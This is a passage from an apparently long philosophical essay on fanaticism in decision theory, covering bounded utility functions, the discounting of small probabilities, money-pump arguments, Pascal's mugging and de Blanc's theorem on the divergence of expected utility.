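In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed to solve the St Petersburg problem with a utility function that rises more and more slowly, but without limit. The square root works in a similar way. An agent who maximises the expected square root of lives saved gives the original game an expected utility of about 2.4, so she values it about as much as saving six people for certain. But in 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger showed that this kind of solution fails if someone changes the prizes. Suppose the game saves 4ⁿ lives instead of 2ⁿ when the first heads comes on flip n. The square roots of the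 prizes are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the expected utility is infinite again:

½ × √4 + ¼ × √16 + ⅛ × √64 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

The same method works against any utility function without an upper limit because, for every n, some prize has a utility of at least 2ⁿ. It fails against a bounded function such as u(v) = v/(v + 10⁶), under which the original game is worth about as much as saving 19 people for certain, and no choice of prizes can raise the game's expected utility above 1.

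Infinite expected utility conflicts with Continuity. Suppose an agent prefers Menger's game to saving 1,000 people, and saving 1,000 people to saving nobody. By Continuity, some chance of playing the game, with nobody saved otherwise, must be exactly as good as saving the 1,000. But any nonzero chance of playing, even one in a trillion, has infinite expected utility and so is better than saving the 1,000. Kosonen concludes that an agent who accepts Continuity and ranks games of this kind by expected utility must have a bounded utility function.

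A stronger result concerns the theory in Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage derived both an agent's probabilities and her utilities from seven postulates about her preferences between acts, where an act is any assignment of outcomes to the possible states of the world. Peter Fishburn proved in *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (1970) that anyone whose preferences satisfy all seven has a bounded utility function.

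The proof assumes that utility has no limit and derives a contradiction. Savage's postulates let us divide the states into events with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If utility has no limit, we can attach a prize with a utility of at least 2ⁿ to the nth event. The resulting game, G, is an act because every assignment of outcomes to states is an act. Let H be the same game with a better prize for the first event. H must be better than G, because they differ only in that prize.

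Savage's seventh postulate (P7) implies that if an agent finds one act at least as good as every possible outcome of another, she finds it at least as good as the other act. Every prize in H has finite utility. If a prize has a utility of a million, the first million and one prizes in G already contribute more than that to G's expected utility, so G is better than that prize. The same reasoning applies to every other prize in H. By P7, G is therefore at least as good as H, which contradicts the previous step.

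The argument for an upper limit depends on P7. The other six postulates are enough to rank acts with finitely many outcomes by expected utility, and they allow utility to grow without limit. An agent can therefore keep unlimited utility by rejecting P7, but then nothing guarantees that her utility function ranks acts with infinitely many outcomes correctly. P7 also seems hard to deny, because it is strange for her to choose an act H if she would rather have another act G than any outcome H could produce.

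In *Utility need not be bounded*, Richard Kennaway replies that the fault lies in how Savage's theory treats infinite games. He compares utility to the area under a curve. Some curves have a finite area, some have an infinite one, and others, such as an endless sine wave, have no defined area. Mathematicians accept this without concluding that numbers must have an upper limit. Kennaway proposes revised axioms that treat games in the same way. They allow everything that Savage's do, and also agents with unlimited utility. Games of infinite utility become "second-class citizens", and the axioms exclude worse-behaved games, such as a St Petersburg game in which every other prize is a loss.

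A commenter objects that this is like claiming to get around Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting systems by leaving out the elections that cause trouble. Some people think they might face one of the excluded games, and they have preferences about it. Kennaway answers that Savage's theory cannot accommodate those preferences either. His axioms deserve some caution because a couple of journals rejected his paper, but he notes that utility can also be unlimited in the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, a rival to Savage's in which an agent cannot construct gambles at will.

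The philosopher Vann McGee also argued that an agent with unbounded utility can be exploited through a series of bets. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, an essay that uses his argument to defend bounded utility, concedes that the proof needs an infinite sequence of bets, which nobody has time to make. Savage's theorem has a similar weakness, because it depends on a game that nobody could offer with finite resources. An agent can consistently have unbounded utility if it excludes such games, but not if it accepts all of Savage's postulates.

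### Refusing nearly certain improvements

An agent with a bounded utility function must reject at least one of the devil's trades, and we can work out which if we specify the function. Suppose the devil starts by guaranteeing that 1,000 lives will be saved, and each trade multiplies the number of lives by ten while cutting the probability of success by 0.1%. With u(v) = v/(v + 10⁶), the agent accepts six trades, which give her a 99.4% chance of saving a billion people. She refuses the seventh, which would raise the number to ten billion.

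The case is even starker if the billion rescues are certain. Saving 10⁹ people has a utility of about 0.999001. A 99.9% chance of saving any larger number, with nobody saved otherwise, has an expected utility below 0.999. She therefore chooses to save the billion, even over a 99.9% chance of saving 10⁸⁰ people.

The limit she adopted to deal with one-in-a-trillion gambles can make her just as cautious when no probability is close to zero or one. Suppose a coin toss decides how many people she saves. Under option A, she saves 10¹⁰ people on heads and 101 on tails. Under option B, she saves 10⁸⁰ on heads and nobody on tails. She prefers A, because going from 10¹⁰ to 10⁸⁰ adds slightly less utility than going from nobody to 101. Beckstead and Thomas give a similar example in which someone turns down an even chance of 10⁸⁰ happy years, rather than 10¹⁰, to avoid an equal chance of one extra second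 of misery.

Defenders can reply that utility is not the same thing as value. The agent can agree that saving ten billion people is ten times as good as saving one billion, and still be unwilling to risk the billion. She then doesn't have to believe that the later lives matter less. But her attitude to risk has to explain all of these choices, and Beckstead and Thomas think the risk aversion required is too extreme to be plausible.

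Another reply is that people have no reliable intuitions about 10⁸⁰ lives, so they should trust simple principles of consistency instead. That may be fair for 10⁸⁰, but a billion is a more familiar scale, since more people than that now live in India. Refusing the seventh trade means giving up nine billion further rescues to avoid a 0.1% cut in the chance of success.

### How many other lives are safe

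The function also makes the agent's choices depend on lives that she cannot affect. Suppose she must choose between saving 1,000 people for certain and a one-in-100,000 (10⁻⁵) chance of a larger prize. If there are no other lives to count, the sure rescue has a utility of about 10⁻³ and the gamble has an expected utility below 10⁻⁵, so she takes the sure rescue however large the prize is.

If a billion other people are already safe whatever she does, total utility starts at about 0.999. Saving 1,000 more then adds only about 10⁻⁹, a million times less than before. A large enough prize can still add almost 0.001, which is only a thousand times less than before. A 10⁻⁵ chance of such a prize is therefore worth up to 10⁻⁸, or ten times as much as the sure rescue. She now prefers the gamble if it could save more than about 111 million people, which is close to the threshold of 100 million for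 someone who maximises expected lives saved.

If B other people are already safe, a large enough prize makes the gamble better than the sure 1,000 whenever the probability of winning exceeds 1,000/(B + 10⁶ + 1,000).

| Other people already safe | The gamble can win if its probability is above |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,001 |
| 10⁹ | About 1 in a million |
| 10¹⁶ | About 1 in 10 trillion |

If 10¹⁶ other people are safe, she accepts even the original one-in-a-trillion gamble once V exceeds about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. That is close to 10¹⁵, the takeover point that the limit was supposed to remove. Whether a bounded function protects her from a given long shot therefore depends on how many people live in places she will never reach.

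She could try to solve this by applying the function only to the people she herself saves. But in Russell's four-state example, she would then prefer the 1,000 certain rescues, with a utility of 0.000999, to the one-in-four chance of saving 4,001, with an expected utility of 0.000996. Once we include the rescue in the other galaxy, the gamble is better by stochastic dominance, so she would be choosing a prospect that is worse by her own measure of how well the world goes.

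If she counts everyone instead, her uncertainty about distant or past lives can lead her to favour new long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a Utopia whose inhabitants have good evidence that past lives were excellent too. A few conspiracy theorists believe that earlier generations faked the records to hide a miserable history. One policy would benefit everyone alive if the records are accurate, and another would benefit only a few people if the conspiracy theorists are right. An agent with a bounded utility function may prefer the second policy, because if the records are accurate, utility is already close to its limit and further benefits add almost nothing.

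The same thing happens with the running function. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that a billion other people are safe and thinks there is a 1% chance that no other people exist. One programme saves a million people if the billion are safe, and the other saves 1,000 people if no one else exists. The smaller programme has about ten times the expected utility, although it is 99 times less likely to save anyone and would save only a thousandth as many people.

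One participant in the discussion *How do bounded utility functions work if you are uncertain* thinks this problem makes little practical difference, since nobody can measure total utility under either view and worrying about well-being in ancient Egypt is futile. But someone who counts lives one for one can ignore the past, because it adds the same amount to every option, whereas an agent with a bounded function must at least estimate how close the world is to the limit.

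### A gamble that is better for Alice

Kosonen argues that a limit on utility can also lead an agent to choose what is better for no one and worse for someone. She considers the view that outcomes are better when they contain more total well-being, combined with the view that an agent should maximise the expectation of a bounded function of that total. She shows that together these views violate Ex Ante Pareto, the principle that one prospect is better overall than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

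The example below adapts one of her cases. The running function now applies to total units of well-being instead of lives. A coin toss determines how well everyone else fares, and the agent can only choose whether Alice takes a gamble on the same toss.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else's total well-being | 10,000,000 | 0 |
| Alice's well-being without the gamble | 10 | 10 |
| Alice's well-being with the gamble | 30 | 5 |

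Alice gains 20 units if a fair coin lands heads and loses 5 if it lands tails, so we can assume that the gamble is better for her even if she is fairly cautious. If she were the only person in the world, the gamble would also raise expected utility under the bounded function. But on heads the world already contains ten million units of well-being, so her extra 20 add only about 0.00000017 to utility. On tails, losing 5 units lowers utility by about 0.000005, thirty times as much. The agent therefore refuses the gamble on Alice's behalf, although it is better for her and makes no difference to anyone else.

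The result does not depend on how Alice feels about risk, as a more general proof by Kosonen shows. The proof uses a gamble that raises or lowers Alice's well-being by the same amount, d, at even odds. Suppose the agent finds this gamble at least as good as no gamble, however much well-being other people have. Then each extra d units of well-being must add at least as much utility as the d units before, so utility rises without limit. If the agent instead always finds no gamble at least as good, utility falls without limit as well-being decreases. A function with both an upper and a lower limit must therefore favour the gamble at some levels of other people's well-being and oppose it at others. But what is good for Alice does not depend on how well off strangers are, so at some level the agent's ranking must conflict with her interests.

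This matters most to utilitarians, because one of their best-known arguments relies on a Pareto principle. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi proved that if each person's good and the overall good both satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the overall ranking respects the Pareto principle, then overall utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. If the number of people has no limit, that sum generally has no limit either. *Utilitarianism is irrational or self-undermining* concludes that a utilitarian who applies a bounded function to total welfare undermines the main arguments for utilitarianism.

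A defender of the limit can use Tarsney's Great Escape to question Ex Ante Pareto. Alice's gain would come in a world that is already going very well, and her loss in a world with almost nothing good in it. Someone who wants to ensure that the world contains at least some well-being can reasonably care about this difference, just as she might prefer the spacecraft that works when there are no other civilisations. The decision would still be hard to justify to Alice, since nobody else gains from it. Kosonen does not treat the result as a reason to prefer ignoring small probabilities, because she thinks that doing so violates Ex Ante Pareto too.

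### A lower limit, and how high to set the upper one

The arguments for an upper limit apply equally to a lower one. Menger's game can be restated with penalties instead of prizes, and Continuity rules out infinitely bad prospects for the same reason it rules out infinitely good ones. Without a lower limit, an agent could still be fanatical about losses, like the agent in Russell's example whose utility for n happy lives is −2⁻ⁿ.

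Near a lower limit, however, the agent becomes extremely risk-seeking instead of extremely cautious. Suppose an outcome with v miserable lives has a utility of −v/(v + 10⁶). A billion miserable lives for certain has a utility of about −0.999001. A 99.9% chance of 10⁸⁰ miserable lives, and otherwise none, has an expected utility of about −0.999, which is slightly higher. The agent therefore prefers to make 10⁸⁰ miserable lives almost certain in exchange for a one-in-1,000 chance of none. Kosonen gives a smaller-scale example in which the chance of one extra lollipop outweighs an equal chance of a vast number of additional unhappy lives. Beckstead and Thomas find this implication especially hard to accept, because further years of suffering do not seem to become less bad.

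The best reply to most of these cases is that the function was badly chosen. The axioms don't require utility to reach half its limit at a million lives. If we replace the 10⁶ in the formula with 10¹⁵, the agent counts lives almost one for one in any choice that affects only people now alive. She refuses a 99.9% chance of saving far more people only when she is already sure of saving about 10¹⁸, which is more than a hundred million times the world's population. The eight billion people on Earth hardly affect her choices between other rescues, although millions of distant civilisations with billions of people each still would.

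But the higher scale also gives her less protection. She takes the one-in-a-trillion gamble once V exceeds 10²⁷, because saving 1,000 people has a utility just under 10⁻¹² and a large enough prize brings the gamble's expected utility even closer to 10⁻¹². If the gamble has a one-in-a-billion chance of success, she takes it once it could save about 1.001 × 10¹² people, only slightly more than the 10¹² required by an agent who maximises expected lives saved.

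## The view that very small probabilities should be ignored

An agent who wants every life to count equally can keep her utility function and change how she treats probabilities instead. In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who had invented the St Petersburg game the year before, suggested that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", however much they add to the expectation.

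### From mortality tables to coin tosses

To follow this advice, she needs to know which probabilities are small enough to ignore. The French naturalist Buffon put the threshold at one in 10,000. He took this to be the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which reasonable people usually ignore. The Marquis de Condorcet chose one in 144,768. Kosonen explains that this was the difference between the daily risks of death for men aged 47 and 37, which Condorcet thought would worry nobody.

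The philosopher Nicholas Smith revived the idea in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014) while trying to put a value on the Pasadena game, a variant of the St Petersburg game in which prizes alternate between gains and losses. Its expected value is the sum 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …, whose total depends on the order in which the terms are added. If the agent ignores outcomes with probabilities below some threshold, only finitely many terms remain and their order makes no difference. Smith holds that a rational agent may ignore small probabilities but need not, and that the threshold might not apply to gambles with finitely many outcomes.

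Bradley Monton goes further in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), arguing that she ought to ignore very small probabilities. He calls this view Nicolausian discounting and sets his own threshold at about one in 2 quadrillion. The chance that a fair coin lands tails 50 times in a row is above that threshold, and the chance of 51 is below it, so only the first 50 terms of the St Petersburg game count. Each term adds one life, which makes the game worth about 50 lives. But the one-in-a-trillion gamble is about 2,000 times more likely to succeed than Monton's threshold requires, so he would have to take it for a large enough V.

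Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* describes the attraction of the view. An agent who ignores very small probabilities avoids the extreme long shots that most people find absurd. In all other cases she still multiplies values by probabilities, which is simple and easy to calculate. She also avoids the excessive caution of an agent with bounded utility. For example, she chooses a 99.9% chance of saving ten billion people over the certainty of saving one billion.

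### Three ways to ignore a probability

The view comes in several versions, which differ in what the agent ignores. A threshold of 1% is far too high for real decisions, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

- State discounting: she lists the possible states of the world, drops every state with a probability below 1%, and compares her options in the states that remain.
- Outcome discounting: for each option separately, she drops every outcome with a probability below 1%.
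- Tail discounting: she lines up each option's outcomes from worst to best, then cuts off the worst 1% and the best 1% of the probability.

Under all three versions, she rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and maximises expected utility.

The economist Kenneth Arrow raised an objection that applies to both state and outcome discounting. An agent can describe almost anything in enough detail to make it improbable. Seven tosses of a fair coin have 128 possible sequences, each with a probability of about 0.8%, so an agent who treats each sequence as a separate state, and whose threshold is higher than that, ignores every state.

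Kosonen proposes counting two states or outcomes as different only if the agent prefers one to the other. This solves the problem with the coin, since nobody cares about the exact sequence. But suppose a programme has a 2% chance of saving a million people. Under outcome discounting, it is worth as much as saving 20,000 people for certain. Now suppose the programme is improved so that it saves 1,000,000, 1,000,001 or 1,000,002 people, each with a probability of two-thirds of 1%. The agent cares about each extra life, so these are three different outcomes. Each falls below the threshold, so she would rather save one person for certain than run the improved programme.

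*Strong longtermism is subject to worries about fanaticism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that she should group neighbouring outcomes before discounting. The three outcomes would then become one outcome of about a million lives with a probability of 2%. This works well here, but elsewhere it is unclear which outcomes are neighbours. In the St Petersburg game, the probability of saving 128 people is 0.78% and of saving 256 is 0.39%. If she keeps these outcomes separate, she ignores both and values the game at about six lives. If she groups them, they pass the threshold together and the game is worth about eight. If she groups all the prizes from 128 upwards, their combined probability is 1.56% and the game has infinite value again.

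Another problem with state discounting is that the relevant states depend on which options the agent compares. In the following case, adapted from Kosonen, someone draws one of 1,000 tickets, and the table shows the number of people saved.

| | Tickets 1–6 | Tickets 7–12 | Tickets 13–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Programme B | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Programme C | 100,000 | 50 | 50 |

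When the agent compares A with B, she has no reason to distinguish among the first twelve tickets. Together they have a probability of 1.2%, so she counts them and prefers A, which saves 1,200 people in expectation. When she compares B with C, the first six tickets form a state of their own with a probability of 0.6%, so she ignores it and prefers B. When she compares C with A, tickets 1–6 and tickets 7–12 are separate states and she ignores both, which leaves C saving 50 people and A saving none. She therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the same kind of cycle that led the academic to keep bribing his dean.

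She can avoid the cycle by using the same division of states for all three programmes. She then ignores the first twelve tickets and chooses B. But if C becomes unavailable, she switches from B to A, although she was never going to choose C.

### Cutting the tails and breaking ties

Tail discounting handles the split programme much better. The agent considers only how likely an option is to do at least as well, or at least as badly, as a given outcome, and these probabilities hardly change when an outcome is divided into nearly identical parts. Whether the programme would save exactly a million people or a few more, she ignores the best 1% of the probability, keeps the remaining 1% chance of saving about a million, and values the programme at about 10,200 certain rescues.

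Tail discounting still seems to conflict with stochastic dominance. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving V lives is better than no chance, but an agent who ignores that chance finds the two equally good. The usual remedy is to break such ties by comparing the options' full expected utilities, including the outcomes she ignored.

The tie-break is not enough to fix outcome discounting. Suppose there are four states, and an improved plan differs from the original only by saving more people in one state.

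| Probability of the state | 49.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 49.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan saves | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Improved plan saves | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

Under outcome discounting, the agent ignores the original plan's 0.4% chance of saving a million people and the improved plan's 0.8% chance. After she rescales the remaining probabilities, the original plan has a 50.2% chance of saving 1,000 people and the improved plan has a 50% chance. She therefore prefers the original plan, which now has an expected 502 people saved compared with 500, and the tie-break doesn't apply.

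Under tail discounting, she cuts the same amount of probability from both plans. The original plan loses its 0.4% chance of saving a million people and 0.6 percentage points of its chance of saving 1,000. The improved plan loses 0.8 and 0.2 percentage points from the same two chances. Each plan then has a value of about 504 lives, and the tie-break favours the improved plan, which saves 8,496 people in expectation, compared with 4,500 for the original.

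The same reasoning applies to any two options with finite expected utilities. If one stochastically dominates the other, it does at least as well at every point when we order each option's outcomes from worst to best. Its average between the 1% and 99% marks therefore cannot be lower. If the two averages are equal, the dominating option must do better somewhere in the tails, so its full expected utility is higher and it wins the tie-break.

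Tail discounting can still fail to stop Pascal's mugger. If the agent already thinks she has a fair chance of going to heaven, Kosonen points out, an outcome as good as the mugger's promise is no longer in the best 1% of what might happen to her. She therefore doesn't ignore it, and she gives the mugger's offer its full weight. She could instead discount gains and losses relative to her present position, rather than final outcomes. But then she ignores her uncertainty about everything else, and Kosonen notes that she must sometimes violate stochastic dominance after all.

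### Why Independence fails

The remaining problem comes from Independence, the axiom about mixing prospects. Gustafsson (2021), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, explains its appeal with a coin toss that decides between a trip to Freedonia and a trip to Sylvania. Adding spending money to the Freedonia trip makes the whole prospect better, because it improves one outcome and leaves the other unchanged.

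An agent who ignores small probabilities cannot always reason like this, because mixing shrinks probabilities and can push them below her threshold. Suppose her utility is proportional to money, and compare two prospects:

- Safe: $1,000 for certain.
- Risky: a 1.5% chance of $10 million, and otherwise nothing.

With tail discounting and a 1% threshold, she cuts the best 1% from Risky, which leaves a 0.5% chance of the prize. After rescaling, this chance is worth about $51,000, so she prefers Risky to Safe.

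Now she gets the prospect she chose only if a coin lands heads, and nothing if it lands tails. Safe becomes a 50% chance of $1,000, which is worth $500 to her. Risky becomes a 0.75% chance of $10 million. That chance lies entirely within the best 1% of outcomes, so she cuts it off and values Risky at zero. She now prefers Safe, although the coin toss halves the chance of winning in both prospects. Raising the prize to $10 trillion would make no difference.

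State and outcome discounting produce the same reversal, and lowering the threshold does not prevent it. For any threshold t below one half, we can give the prize a probability between t and 2t. Both methods then count the prize when it is offered alone, but ignore it when winning also depends on a coin toss, which halves the probability to below t.

### Paying for what she could have had free

Kosonen turns this failure into a money pump. In the case of Safe and Risky, the agent holds a ticket that pays $1,000 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it lands heads, a trader will offer to exchange her $1,000 for Risky. Before the toss, she can pay him $10 not to make the offer.

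She works backwards. If the coin lands heads and the trader makes his offer, she will prefer Risky and accept. So if she doesn't pay now, she has a half chance of Risky, which she values at zero. If she pays, she gets $990 on heads and loses $10 on tails, which is worth $490 to her, so she pays. But she could have kept her $10 and refused the exchange, which would have left her $10 richer whichever way the coin landed. The trader could have asked for any sum below $500.

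This pump is a more serious problem for the view than the dean's was. Unlike the academic, whose preferences were cyclic, a tail discounter has complete and transitive preferences. She respects stochastic dominance whenever she compares two prospects, and she foresees every offer, but she still chooses a course of action that is sure to leave her worse off than another available one.

Kosonen's example shows how much risk an agent who ignores very small probabilities will accept beforehand. Suppose the agent has a 98% chance of receiving $1. In the other 2% of cases, she must choose between getting nothing and tossing a coin, which wins her $1 on heads and costs her $1 million on tails. If she has to choose, she will take nothing. But beforehand the loss has a probability of only 1%, so she ignores it. If she could commit in advance, she would commit to tossing the coin, because that raises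 her chance of winning $1 from 98% to 99%. She would do the same if the loss were $1 billion.

The agent would escape the money pump through resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it even when she comes to prefer something else. But in this example she would then have to toss the coin, and Kosonen thinks no reasonable person would do so. Kosonen notes the possible reply that calling this commitment irrational just amounts to calling it irrational to ignore a 1% risk, which is the point in dispute. The reply is fair but incomplete. A threshold of one in 2 quadrillion also makes the commitment look less foolish, since the agent will then almost certainly never face the coin. But if she does face it, she still has an even chance of losing $1 million for the sake of $1.

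### Jumps and tie-breaks

Kosonen also shows that ignoring small probabilities violates Continuity. The original rescue illustrates this for outcome discounting. Let A save 10¹⁵ people, B save 1,000 and C save nobody. Continuity requires some mixture of A and C to be worth exactly 1,000 lives, the value of B. But a 1% chance of A is worth about 10¹³ lives to the agent, and any smaller chance is worth nothing, so no mixture has that value.

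Tail discounting has no such jump, because the value of the mixture rises smoothly from zero once the chance of A passes 1%. The tie-break causes the violation instead. Suppose plan B has a 99% chance of saving 1,000 people and a 1% chance of saving nobody. Plan A is the same except that, in 0.5% of cases, it saves a million instead of 1,000. After the agent cuts the tails, both plans save 1,000 people for certain, and the tie-break favours A. Now suppose there is also a one-in-a-trillion chance that A goes wrong and saves nobody. The chance of saving nobody is then slightly above 1%, so the cut no longer removes all of it, and A's value falls just below 1,000. She now prefers B, and would do so however small the added risk, even though A has a 0.5% chance of saving 999,000 more people.

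This is a milder version of the strict priority rankings that the Continuity axiom normally excludes. Kosonen regards the money pump against Independence as the harder problem. But the example is awkward for someone who wanted to stop tiny probabilities from deciding her choices, because here a one-in-a-trillion risk determines what she chooses.

### One choice or a whole series

Small risks can also add up, as Yoaav Isaacs objected to Nicholas Smith in *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016). Suppose each press of a button pays an agent $1 and has a 0.5% chance of killing her. If she ignores probabilities below 1%, she ignores the chance of death and presses. If she gets the same offer 1,000 times and reasons the same way each time, she has a 99.3% chance of dying and can win at most $1,000.

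Smith and Monton both answer that she should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. If she treats the 1,000 presses as one decision, the probability of death is far above any sensible threshold, so she does not press the button.

This is a good answer to the button, but it makes the view depend on which choices belong together. Buffon's 56-year-old ignores a one-in-10,000 chance of dying today. If the risk stayed the same, he would have about a 52% chance of dying within twenty years. He ought to make a will, but on any particular day he can ignore the only risk that gives him a reason to make it that day. The view does not determine whether he should assess his risk by the day or by the hour, which is Arrow's problem of how finely to divide outcomes, applied to time.

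Kosonen adds that the answer does not help with her money pump, which involves only two choices, and those are not much alike. The agent could instead apply her threshold to whole plans. Before the toss, the best plan is to keep the ticket, pay nothing and refuse the exchange. But if the coin lands heads, she must turn down a prospect she values at $51,000 and keep $1,000, because the coin could have landed tails.

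The difficulty grows when different people face the risks. In one of Kosonen's cases, an asteroid is heading for Earth and many defence stations each have a tiny chance of stopping it. With 1,000 stations that each have an independent 0.5% chance, they will almost certainly succeed if they all try. But if every operator ignores her own 0.5% chance and saves the small cost of trying, the asteroid hits. The operators could instead consider what they can achieve together, as Smith and Monton recommend for a single person's choices. But then whether an operator should launch depends on how many other stations exist, even if they are far away and she cannot influence them. She would not launch if hers were the only station.

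In another of her cases, somebody fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and each person's chance of being hit is small enough to ignore. If each of them discounts that chance, the shot is better for everybody, although it is very likely to injure someone. An agent who discounts small probabilities must therefore either approve of the shot or give up Ex Ante Pareto, as an agent with bounded utility does.

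### Where to put the threshold

No threshold seems to rule out only the gambles that people object to. With a 1% threshold, the agent accepts 4,602 of the devil's trades, which leave her with a 99% chance of dying that night. She refuses the next one, although the devil offers it on the same terms as the others. With Monton's threshold, she accepts more than 35,000 trades and ends up with about a one in 2 quadrillion chance of surviving the night.

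Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that ignoring small probabilities raises a problem beyond where to set the threshold. In some lotteries every outcome is improbable, and it would be absurd to ignore all of those outcomes. The discounter therefore needs a procedure for distinguishing them from the improbable outcomes she wants to ignore. Cibinel argues that any such procedure leads either to cyclic preferences or to fanatical verdicts as bad as those the discounter was trying to avoid.

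Tail discounting avoids the kind of cycle shown by the programmes with 1,000 tickets, but Cibinel applies the dilemma to it as well, and it can still lead to fanaticism. Suppose the agent already has a 1% chance of saving 10¹⁸ people. She can either raise this chance by one in a trillion or save 1,000 other people for certain. The original 1% already fills the tail she ignores, so she counts the extra one in a trillion. It is worth about a million lives to her, so she lets the 1,000 die. She adopted discounting to avoid such choices, yet with a larger prize she would do the same for an even smaller increase.

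One reply is that the threshold is vague, which Kosonen thinks might reduce the problem somewhat. Monton thinks each person can choose her own threshold, within reason. Both suggestions make the threshold seem less arbitrary, but neither resolves the case above. Wherever a person sets the threshold, some prize is large enough that a tiny shift in probability across it outweighs the 1,000 lives.

Rethink Priorities offers a more principled way to set the threshold, based on the quality of the evidence. Our evidence is often too coarse to distinguish a probability of one in a trillion from zero, and it may be reasonable to round down a probability that we cannot tell apart from zero. The threshold then depends on how good the agent's evidence is, so it can vary from question to question. This approach fits the case of the mugger, whose powers nobody knows how to estimate. But it gives the agent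 no reason to ignore the odds in a fair lottery, which she can calculate exactly however small they are.

The agent might instead ignore whatever she knows will not happen. Kosonen describes a money pump against this proposal too. Ticket A pays a huge prize if the agent guesses all seven lottery numbers, and ticket B pays a modest one if she guesses at least five. Suppose she knows that A will not win but does not know this about B. She holds B, and if she gets five numbers right, someone will offer to swap B for A. She would accept, because she would no longer know that she had missed the other two. But she now considers A worthless, so she pays in advance to prevent the offer, even though she could have kept B without paying anything.

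In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Martin Smith judges how small a risk is by how abnormal the circumstances would have to be for it to happen, rather than by how improbable it is. He calls this normic risk. On this account, an agent can ignore the possibility that a stranger has magic powers because it would take something very strange to make it true. Splitting an outcome into many parts does not let the agent ignore all of them, since the whole is as normal as its most normal part. But it is no more abnormal for one ticket to win a fair lottery than for any other. If a draw among a trillion tickets settles whether V people live, the agent cannot dismiss the winning ticket as abnormal and must count the gamble at its full expected value.

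## The view that belief should fall as the promised stakes rise

An agent who ignores small probabilities accepts that a gamble has, say, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a vast number of lives, but refuses to act on that probability. Some writers think her mistake was to assign a probability that high. On their view, a stranger's promise to save 10¹⁰⁰ people in exchange for her wallet deserves a credence below one in a trillion. If she believes such promises only as much as she should, she can multiply values by probabilities as usual and still refuse to hand over her wallet.

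### How fast belief has to fall

Let p(N) be the probability an expected-utility maximiser gives to a claim that her action would save N people. The claim adds N × p(N) lives to the action's expected value. To prefer 1,000 certain rescues however large N is, she must keep N × p(N) below 1,000, so p(N) must fall at least as fast as 1/N.

| Credence in the claim | Expected lives if N = 10⁴ | If N = 10⁸ | If N = 10¹⁶ |
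|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√N | 100 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 1/N | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/N² | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ |

Some early readers of *Pascal's Mugging* thought she could do without this condition, because paying the mugger might be just as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them. But the two probabilities would have to be almost exactly equal. With 10¹⁰⁰ lives at stake, a difference of 10⁻⁹⁰ between them is still worth ten billion lives, and the mugger's words are slight evidence for one possibility over the other.

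A preference for simple hypotheses fails to meet the condition when an enormous number has a short description. Writing out a number N in binary takes about log₂ N bits. Since Solomonoff induction halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, this cuts the probability by a factor of about N, as the condition requires. But some enormous numbers, like the mugger's 3↑↑↑↑3, have much shorter descriptions. We can write a googolplex, which is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰, in eleven characters as 10^(10^100). At eight bits per character, naming it makes the mugger's claim only about 3 × 10²⁶ times less probable.

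Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Pascal's Muggle* that assigning lower probabilities to more complex hypotheses doesn't protect the agent once the promised stakes are large enough. If the mugger offers to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives, the agent can reply that a full description of his magic powers would take more than 332 bits, which puts the probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If he offers to save a googolplex lives, the same reply would require her to claim that the description takes more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits, when the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

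### De Blanc's theorem

The trouble is not limited to muggers. As de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved, an agent who reasons in roughly this way may be unable to calculate the expected utility of anything new. He models the agent's environment as an unknown function that turns each of her actions into an outcome, and makes three assumptions:

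- She gives a positive probability to every computable environment that fits what she has seen so far. An environment is computable if some computer program reproduces it.
- These probabilities have a computable floor. Given a program's place in a list of all programs, we can calculate a number above zero that its probability is sure to equal or exceed.
- Her utility function has no limit, and its absolute value is always at least as large as that of some computable function that also has no limit.

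She finds the expected utility of an untried action by multiplying its utility in each environment by that environment's probability and adding the results. The theorem shows that this sum does not converge to a finite value.

De Blanc's proof uses environments whose utility grows faster than their probability shrinks. Let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs produces. No computable function stays above B for ever, because if one did, somebody could write a program whose output exceeds the function's value at the program's own place in the list. De Blanc turns each record-breaking program into an environment that fits the agent's evidence and has a utility at least as large as the record. Since the floor on the agent's probabilities is computable, so is 1 divided by the floor, and B must exceed that infinitely often. Each time it does, utility multiplied by probability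 is at least 1, so the expected-utility sum has infinitely many terms of at least that size and cannot converge.

De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extends the result to an agent who acts and observes repeatedly. He calls a bounded utility function perhaps the simplest way to avoid the result, but lists others. The agent could consider fewer hypotheses, use a utility function that no program can compute, or care about something other than her own perceptions. The 2009 theorem assumes that she cares only about her perceptions, which De Blanc compares to caring about how one perceives one's family instead of about the family.

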